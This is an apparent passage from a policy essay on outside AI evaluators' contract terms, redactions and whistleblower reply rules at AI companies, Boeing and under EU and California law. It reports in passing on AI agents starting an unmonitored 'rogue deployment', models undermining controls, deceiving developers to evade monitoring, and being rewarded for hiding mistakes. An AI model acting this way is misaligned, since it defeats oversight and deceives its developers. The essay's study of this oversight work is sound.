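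The roadmap argument is a strong reason to withhold a training method or the figures on how Anthropic divides its computing power. It is a weaker reason to withhold METR's grounds for preferring one interpretation of the evidence to another, at least where METR could state them without the underlying figures. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A second decimal place seems unlikely to help a competitor, although a detailed breakdown by type of research might.

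Someone outside both organisations could check the full text without publishing it. thezvi suggests Congress subpoena it, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Anthropic plans to host embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company for longer, but McCandlish described that as separate from METR's assessment.

### Anthropic's own employees

The fear of helping other developers is a much weaker reason for keeping the full report from Anthropic's own staff, but it is still a reason for some limits, because people change employers and a company may sensibly restrict its most valuable methods to the teams that use them. METR accepted similar limits in 2025, when only a small group of its own staff could read the pilot report at first.

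According to thezvi's extracts, the two Anthropic researchers whom METR believed knew the most about measuring the acceleration met its team frequently during the 2026 assessment, collected data and gave feedback. Their help probably prevented many errors, but they were also the people most likely to share the company's usual interpretation of its own numbers, so they were no substitute for a colleague who disagreed with it.

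An employee who had read both August versions and thought the public one was misleading could have treated this as a breach of the policy. Under the 2024 rules, the employee's report would have gone to the responsible scaling officer. By November 2026, according to NDTV, that was McCandlish, who had publicly defended the redactions to METR's assessment. If reports still go through his office, the option of going to a director instead matters because it lets staff bypass him.

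Staff who supplied evidence can learn from the public version how METR treated some of it. In informal Slack polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. But an employee who told METR about a bottleneck can't check whether METR understood the point, because Anthropic removed that part of the analysis from the public version.

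## Contract terms and proposed standards for outside AI evaluators

The contract between an AI company and an outside evaluator largely determines what anyone else learns from the evaluation. Under one of METR's several 2026 contracts, four companies gave it internal information and none could veto its report. Under another, OpenAI's communications team had to approve a post on METR's own website. OpenAI's newest agreements, from November, provide findings to a board committee, some of its researchers and the public. None of the published terms promises anything to an employee who raised a concern, and Apollo Research's terms make it harder for that employee to talk to the evaluators privately.

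### Four companies in one report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents in use in February and March 2026 could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it very resistant to the companies' security and monitoring.

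Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. It also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

None of the four had the right to approve that public report. As a courtesy, they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts, which had required it to submit some reports for approval.

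The project's independence still had limits. A company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers know which four companies stayed but not whether any others dropped out. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it thought the missing fact was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some supporting details were removed without a note.

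METR also held back some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question, which is ordinary caution. But it also tried not to invite safety comparisons between the companies, because it needed to stay on good terms with all of them. Those comparisons would have been especially useful to an employee who suspects that her company monitors its agents worse than its rivals do.

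### When the company approves the text

In June, METR (2026) published a post on its test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which it conducted under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the model, its raw chain of thought, and updated answers to the questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post, although METR had not needed OpenAI's approval a month earlier for the Frontier Risk Report, which was based partly on the original answers.

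Lawyers can check a text for trade secrets. Secrecy is a weaker reason to give a communications team the right of approval, because that team normally looks after the company's reputation. METR disclosed the condition at the top of the post, which at least lets readers take it into account.

Companies used to control even more of the reporting. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, included outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which left the company to judge what was relevant.

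The monitoring pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran inside OpenAI in July and August 2026 had more restrictive terms than the Hugging Face investigation, although the two overlapped. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose those redactions independently, whereas they could mark most of the cuts in the Hugging Face report. An OpenAI engineer who read both publications could have learned only from the evaluators' description of the terms that the pilot summary was much less complete.

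Anthropic has used a milder arrangement. The company could review and edit the summary of METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### The promises of September 2026

In September, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, and the company agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or how they would report.

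On 29 September, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed it. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and does not set out how the reviews should work. A company could therefore comply by hiring an auditor whose report only its executives read.

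### What the companies asked for in October

The negotiations went less smoothly than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they had learned to a rival. One proposal would have company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

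The sources were anonymous, and both companies objected to parts of the account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

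Neither reply fully answers the complaint. Anthropic's right to approve a new firm's reports is a form of editorial control, even if temporary. OpenAI's "standard practice" did not cover its own monitoring pilot, whose terms became public two weeks later, or the June post that its communications team had to approve. Both fell under older contracts, so OpenAI may have been describing the practice it now intends to follow.

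Reuters also saw an example of the contracts the companies already use with some evaluators. Its wording can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with, and the effect depends on how "confidential" is defined. The evaluator can still write a useful report if the term covers only model weights and training methods, but if it covers everything learned during the evaluation, the company can block nearly all of the report.

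### Faculty and the evaluators' letter

Anthropic had by then chosen its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. What Faculty could see and how it would report were still undecided. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic would presumably have the right to approve its reports. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

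A public letter from evaluators, also issued in September, set minimum conditions for this kind of work. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It calls for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the companies, and be protected from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, it also argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

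Faculty is an awkward choice under that last condition because Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it has been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would provide their own funding.

Unpaid evaluators also face pressure. METR took no fee for its work on the Hugging Face attack but admitted that wanting to stay on good terms with companies had affected its drafting. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A rule against commercial ties removes one reason to go easy on a company, but evaluators will still want to keep their access.

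The letter's demand for protection from retaliation also matters to employees. An engineer who loses her job after speaking to an evaluator is in a much weaker position than an evaluator who loses access after a critical report, because the evaluator can say so publicly and may have other clients.

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of any of them.

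Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That could cover most of the evidence, since embedded evaluators are there to see non-public information. Transluce may disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how much it could check.

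The complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This improves on the Hugging Face investigation, where no published term guaranteed the directors a copy. If OpenAI's managers don't resolve a dispute over redactions, Transluce can take it directly to the committee.

Apollo's assessment is larger, with six of its staff working inside OpenAI for four months to check whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to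 assess them.

METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than what METR had proposed. Goodfire will work more like a consultant, analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publishing some of what it learns. The announced terms mention no other employees below board level who will receive findings. The researchers will receive them because they can use them to fix the models, whether or not any of them had raised a concern.

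| Engagement | What the company or its board gets | What the public gets | Control over the public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | A private report for each company | One report on all four | Companies can remove their own non-public facts but cannot veto the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol test, June 2026 | The post before publication | METR's post | OpenAI's communications and legal teams must approve it |
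| Monitoring pilot, July to August 2026 | A 61-page report | A broad summary | OpenAI can redact; the evaluators cannot independently disclose the redactions |
| Transluce, from December 2026 | Unredacted findings for the board's safety committee | A report on released models only | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can disclose whether they mattered |
| Apollo, announced November 2026 | The text before publication, to request redactions | Two reports | OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

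Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI approves the members of some teams and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Transluce's own terms confirm that OpenAI approves team members. Transluce also wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi thinks the agreements may well satisfy the accord but fall well short of Altman's earlier pledge, which OpenAI did not mention. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalls that in his last week there he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating, given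 what Altman had promised, and nobody had a good answer.

The first public dispute came within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not giving the access it had committed to and had interpreted the whole assessment as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so it is hard to say who is right. But the public learned of this dispute at the start of the work, whereas in the Hugging Face case it did not learn how much the evaluators had struggled to get records until they published.

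### What happens when an employee approaches the evaluators

Apollo's team may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR article. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

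Suppose an OpenAI engineer believes that a training run rewarded models for hiding mistakes, and her manager has dismissed her concern. The run is within Apollo's remit, so she goes to the evaluators. If she is not on the approved list, they have to tell OpenAI before they can listen to her. She must then decide whether her concern is worth identifying herself to the company she is complaining about, shortly after it fired two people who say they lost their jobs because of how they talked to evaluators.

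Even when OpenAI approves a conversation with an employee, Apollo cannot publish what it learns there unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is easier to defend than the approval requirement, because an employee can be mistaken or rely on secondhand claims, as Ilya Sutskever partly did in his memo about Altman. Apollo may also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions, so OpenAI can't make a claim disappear simply by not answering.

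The approval rule has a weaker justification. OpenAI presumably worries that casual conversations could reveal secrets unrelated to the assessment, but Apollo's staff have already agreed to keep such information confidential, and OpenAI can redact it from the report. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but this does little for an engineer they have never heard of. BP's hourly workers had a better arrangement with the Baker Panel.

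Apollo's published terms don't cover what the engineer hears afterwards. She may find her concern in one of the two reports, if Apollo could confirm it and OpenAI did not cut it. If it is missing, she won't know whether Apollo rejected it, Apollo never examined it, or OpenAI redacted it.

### What proposed standards would require

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, would replace these separately negotiated contracts with standard terms. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. Its proposed tiers of access include a full copy for the board and a lightly redacted version for staff. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce already provides the board's copy, but no announced agreement provides the staff version.

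The proposal would also make a short version more informative. Every report would have the same structure: scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The level of assurance, from one to four, shows how much the auditors took on trust. At the first level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, they rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Under the proposal, leading companies should aim for the second level soon. An employee who reads that her company passed a level-one audit would know that this did not prove managers had answered the auditors' questions honestly.

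Audit findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held, because a model can change within days of an assessment. This is sensible, but it adds to the distribution problem because someone has to tell readers when a finding has lapsed. A worker who was never on the list to receive the report is unlikely to get that notice.

To keep auditors independent, the paper proposes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts that would stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. A separate body would oversee the auditors, as one does for financial auditors in the United States. These measures would make reports more trustworthy to whoever receives them, but would not get a report to the person whose warning prompted the audit.

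### Reports to California and Washington

California's SB 53, the main state law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model that states how far outside evaluators were involved, but as passed it does not require an outside audit. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. Few of the private contracts have such strict rules on explaining redactions.

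The law also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law does not specify what information about internal use those summaries should contain. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger a mandatory incident report, because the law defines a critical incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

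Under these provisions, the recipients are the state and the public. Employees can read whatever the developer publishes, but they have no right to the unredacted text or to the summaries sent to the state. The law's separate whistleblower protections don't entitle anyone to an evaluator's report.

In June 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause public reports of its model reviews while the administration implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, linked the instruction to worries that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The unit was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government. Its public reports had been one of the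 few ways employees could read an outside assessment of their company's models without relying on the company to release it.

### Trade secrets, rivals and staff

A competitor could gain a lot from some of what an embedded evaluator sees. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in AI evaluations, lists the model's weights first among the things a developer may want to hide. Weights are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and they cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. No audit report would print them, but training methods, plans for unreleased models and the division of computing power between projects are harder cases, because an evaluator may need to discuss them to explain a risk. One of Reuters's sources said this overlap led to arguments and redactions.

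Some of that conflict is avoidable. Goyal and colleagues ran simulated audits with varying amounts of access, data and computing power. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model's internals when estimating whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently. But access to the model's internal layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false answer. A company can therefore protect some secrets by giving the auditor more queries instead of more access, but not when the auditor is checking whether the company itself is cheating.

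Charnock and colleagues suggest sorting the details an auditor sees by audience. A developer could tell the public what kinds of task its internal models do, and share the exact training pipelines and the models' degree of autonomy only with trusted outsiders and regulators. It could also publish rounded figures on computing power, or disclose a model's family after a short delay. They concede that none of this removes the risk to a company's reputation. Nor should it, because embarrassment, unlike a trade secret, is not a good reason to withhold information, and Apollo's terms rightly exclude it as grounds for a cut.

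The argument is much weaker when applied to employees. Under American law, a company generally keeps its rights in a trade secret it shares with staff who have a duty to protect it, and AI companies' employees have normally signed confidentiality agreements. California's refinery rule relies on the same kind of agreement.

Companies still have reasons to withhold some findings from staff. California largely refuses to enforce noncompete agreements, so an engineer can read a report and start at a competitor the following week. OpenAI's protocols for assessors, by contrast, include cooling-off periods. Each extra reader also makes a leak more likely and its source harder to trace.

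These are reasons to leave a training method out of the staff version, but not to leave out the conclusions, the list of what the evaluators could not check, or the answer to a concern about the reader's own work. A researcher who helped run the training already knows the method, so she would learn only an outsider's assessment of it from the report.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The restriction is meant to keep competitors from learning about upcoming models, but it also affects OpenAI's employees, who already know the models exist and work with them every day. They won't learn what Transluce found unless the company decides to show them the unredacted report.

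## Rules that require a reply to the person who raised a concern

Most of the Boeing employees an outside panel interviewed did not know whether anyone had resolved the problems they raised, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*, a reprint of a 2024 Seattle Times article. The panel wanted Boeing to tell employees what happened to their reports. EU and California law now require some AI developers to do the same, and OpenAI has promised something similar in its own policy. Employees can get a reply under any of these rules, but none entitles them to read what an outside evaluator wrote.

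### What the panel found at Boeing

Congress ordered the review in 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, chose the panel's members, and they worked from March 2023 to February 2024. By law, the panel sent its report to the FAA and to committees of Congress. The report is also public as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

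The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions, and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, each at least an hour long. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a board member, and the panel spoke to them online or at six company sites. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them first, which may have made them more guarded. The panel's members had signed a non-disclosure agreement with Boeing, so the public report contains none of the company's proprietary information.

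The panel found that people who submit a report "are not consistently informed of the outcome", and gave no percentage. This is milder than the wording in The Seattle Times, which may have come from panel members who spoke at the Senate hearing the newspaper was covering.

Boeing had several reporting systems, and employees did not understand which to use or when. The main one was Speak Up, an online portal launched in 2019. Many employees doubted that it would keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. But the panel could not verify that managers recorded these concerns or dealt with them systematically. A manager could also end up investigating a report from his own team while deciding that team's pay and promotions.

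Javier de Luis, a member of the panel, told the senators that workers at one station said the problem they found most often was debris left inside the plane, which they would report and clean out. When he asked whether they ever traced its source, they replied that someone was supposed to fix it. If Boeing had been required to reply to those workers, someone would have had to look for the source.

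The panel's 53 recommendations included that Boeing give the person who reports a concern timely feedback on the investigation's progress and on how the company resolved the concern, and that it announce the resulting changes across the company. The panel also wanted Boeing to log and track safety concerns that employees raise informally with managers. It went further for test pilots and flight crews, recommending that management formally acknowledge and answer every concern they raise about the safety of flight and show the FAA the whole correspondence on request.

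In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations and said it was tracking the completion of each, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### What Boeing changed

Boeing first responded that it had taken important steps but had more work to do (Koenig, 2024, *Boeing safety ‘disconnect’ ripped in scathing report*). The most relevant later changes are to Speak Up. According to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), people who submit a report now get real-time status updates and a private dashboard to track it. All employees can see more data on the volume and outcomes of reports. Boeing also stopped assigning reports to the direct manager of the person who made them.

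On paper, this meets the panel's criticism of Speak Up fairly well. But employees who raise a concern in conversation with a manager, which the panel found most preferred to do, don't get a dashboard. The actions Boeing highlights include a stronger Speak Up channel but no system for recording what managers hear. A status update can also be uninformative, because "closed" may mean that an engineer redesigned a part or that nobody found anything wrong with it.

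Employees are using Speak Up more. In spring 2024 Boeing told the Seattle Times that reports had risen 500% in a year. In its safety report, Boeing later gave a rise of 220% from 2023 to 2024, or slightly more than triple. The higher figure presumably reflects a surge after January 2024, when a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Boeing writes on its website that reporting "nearly quadrupled" between 2023 and 2025, so reports probably grew by no more than about a quarter in 2025.

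Boeing attributes the increase to growing trust. That is plausible, but the totals don't show how much the dashboard contributed. In 2024 the company also paused work for safety discussions at dozens of sites and trained nearly 160,000 employees to identify and report hazards, and employees had just seen the door plug accident on the news.

Boeing does not seem to have published the share of people who learned the outcome of their report, which would be a more useful figure. Boeing (2026) reports that its separate ethics office received 4,624 requests for an investigation in the year to October 2025. It says the office had enough information to investigate 3,324 of them, and that 42% of requests were substantiated. These numbers don't show whether the company told anyone what it had concluded. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports that answers to every repeated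 question were more positive in a November 2025 staff survey than in one nine months earlier, but that employees still wanted leaders to listen and take action.

An outside firm already asks the Boeing employees who approve work on the FAA's behalf whether anyone has interfered with them. The share who said yes fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 8.9% in 2024. The same firm could ask everyone who used Speak Up whether they had heard back.

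Two former Boeing managers argue that the underlying problems persist, according to Zonebourse's *Boeing : huit ans après les crashs des 737 MAX*. But Boeing's current safety chief, Don Ruhmann, agrees with the panel about what staff need. In November 2026 he told a conference in Montreal that employees who feel heard, respected and protected will keep coming forward, according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026).

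The engineers' union at Boeing said that two members had received identical bad performance reviews in 2022, after arguing with supervisors over safety practices for six months. Boeing called the allegations unsubstantiated. The union's director said the company had not shared its report with the union, although federal law required it to, according to Fortune (2024). Without the report, the union knew Boeing's conclusion but could not examine how the company had reached it.

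### Does feedback lead to more reports?

Hospital staff also give the lack of an answer as a reason for not reporting. In *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006), Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six hospitals in South Australia, with a response rate of more than 70%. Nearly all of them knew that their hospital had an incident reporting system. Both groups named lack of feedback most often as a barrier to using it (58% of doctors and 62% of nurses).

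This is good evidence about what staff resent, but weaker evidence about what they would do, since people who skip a form because it is long may give a more respectable reason. Evans and colleagues did not test whether staff who received feedback later reported more. A hospital could test this by sending individual replies to staff who raise concerns on half its wards, chosen at random, and comparing the number of reports from the two groups of wards over the following year.

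The wards that get answers may not always report more. A nurse who learns that her report led to a new infusion pump will probably file another, but one who gets three letters in a row saying that the hospital will take no action may give up sooner than if she had heard nothing. Encouraging more reports is also only one reason to reply, because a reply lets a nurse correct the investigator's mistakes even if she never reports again.

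### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets the most demanding general rule on the content of a reply. It applies through member states' national laws. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel for reporting breaches of EU law in the fields the directive covers. Whoever runs the channel must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If the report is never acknowledged, the three months start when the seven days run out.

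Article 5 defines feedback as information about what the organisation has done or plans to do in response to the report, and why. A bare statement that the case is closed therefore should not count. The directive's preamble, which guides how courts read it, adds that the person who raised the concern should always learn the progress and outcome of the investigation, though the company may withhold details that would harm the inquiry or the rights of the person accused.

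The three-month limit applies even if the investigation is unfinished. An employer still waiting for an outside expert at that point must tell the person who raised the concern what it is doing and why, and should say when it will provide more information.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Before that, an employee of an AI company had to fit a concern into a field the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, so an employee who reports that her company skipped such an evaluation is reporting a possible infringement.

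The directive protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach. It covers contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. But it is little help to a researcher who thinks that a lawful test was badly designed, and the same is true of Anthropic's internal process for reporting breaches of its policy.

An employee may also report to a national authority, either directly or after reporting to the company. The authority must give her feedback within three months, or six in justified cases, and tell her the final outcome under national procedures. If nobody takes appropriate action in time after she reports to an authority, the directive protects her when she goes public. This gives both the company and the authority a reason to answer on time. The directive does not list a late or missing reply among the offences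 member states must punish, so any direct penalty depends on national law.

### California's monthly updates

California requires more frequent updates, but for a narrower group of people. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, adds a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. A large frontier developer must provide a reasonable internal process through which a covered employee can report anonymously. It must then give the person who made the report monthly updates on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken.

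A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A "covered employee" is an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

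The definition clearly includes a member of a safety team and probably includes an engineer who runs the monitoring of AI agents. It is much less likely to include an engineer who builds the billing system and sees a worrying message in a shared channel, and it excludes contractors. People outside the definition can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but SB 53 doesn't entitle them to the monthly update.

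The employee must also believe in good faith either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The second condition is much easier to meet, because the law requires a large developer to comply with its own published safety framework. An employee can therefore report a breach of that framework without having to argue that it created a catastrophic risk.

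The developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It may withhold a report from any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. Quarterly sharing would have been useful at several of the organisations in earlier sections, whose directors learned of warnings late or only from the executives concerned. The rule does not specify how complete the shared material must be, so a diligent board should ask for the original reports instead of a table of them.

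Unlike the EU directive, SB 53 doesn't require a company to give reasons for its actions. "We have completed our investigation and taken no further action" would be a poor update, but a company could argue that it is lawful because it gives the status and the actions. The law prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, and that prohibition is not expressly limited to public statements. A company that falsely told the employee it had run a test could therefore be in more trouble than one that told her very little.

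California's SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaches of several other duties, such as publishing a framework and following it, but not for missing a monthly update. A court may award lawyers' fees to a plaintiff who successfully sues over a breach of the whistleblower section. An anonymous employee, however, would have to give up her anonymity to sue.

An employee can also report to the state attorney general, but SB 53 does not require the attorney general to tell her anything afterwards. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised and combined details of these disclosures. She might recognise her own case in it if very few people had reported.

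### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other frontier developer, and released a longer version in January 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said people can raise concerns with managers, HR, Compliance or Legal, or through an anonymous Integrity Line. The Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of possible breaches of law or policy, and may share certain issues with the board's Audit Committee.

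The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI employees on speaking up, had sent OpenAI a critique of its 2024 policy, which left any feedback to the company's discretion. OpenAI replied that it was already working on a revision. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the new 13-page policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations.

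Under the new policy, OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It also promises to check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing a case, but only if the case involved retaliation, discrimination or harassment. AI safety concerns have their own category, which includes gaps in testing and violations of the company's safety framework. Subject experts and senior leaders review these concerns, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may also review them.

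The two-day acknowledgement is faster than the EU directive's seven days. But AIWI says the policy's text falls short of SB 53 in several places. It provides for one update, at 30 days, but the law requires monthly updates. It does not mention quarterly reports to officers and directors, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI also wanted it to include the legally required notice of employees' legal rights, though a company can give that notice through a poster or an annual letter.

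OpenAI must follow the law whatever its policy contains, and AIWI accepts that the company may already do all of this in practice. The omissions still matter because an employee who has read only the policy will not know she is owed a second update, and so will not complain if it doesn't arrive.

The policy is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because it does not restrict which employees can use the anonymous channel for concerns under the law. The engineer from the billing system could apparently use it too. AIWI praised this but was not certain that OpenAI intended it.

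AIWI also found no way to appeal, and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. This is a serious gap, because an employee who spots a mistake in the reply may have nobody to tell except the people who wrote it. The Security team's role may also discourage employees from raising concerns, because the team took part in the inquiry that preceded the dismissals of October 2026.

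AIWI advises anyone with a high-stakes concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting it internally. The group helps people find such lawyers, so it isn't neutral, but the advice is sensible because a company's own lawyers act for the company. The policy does not establish that its promises against retaliation are legally enforceable beyond what statutes already require, and the same is presumably true of its promises of a reply.

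### What other developers have published

As of January 2026, according to AIWI, Anthropic had published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies. Employees at those three companies could presumably read the policies internally, but outsiders, including people considering a job there, could not compare the terms with OpenAI's.

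The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July, using evidence up to early June. Seven outside experts scored each company's governance on four indicators: its structure and mandate, the transparency of its whistleblowing policy, the quality of that policy, and its culture and record on reporting.

| Company | Governance and accountability grade, July 2026 |
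|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- |
| Meta | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- |
| Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The reviewers found the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A promise to reply within 30 days does little good if staff are afraid to raise concerns.

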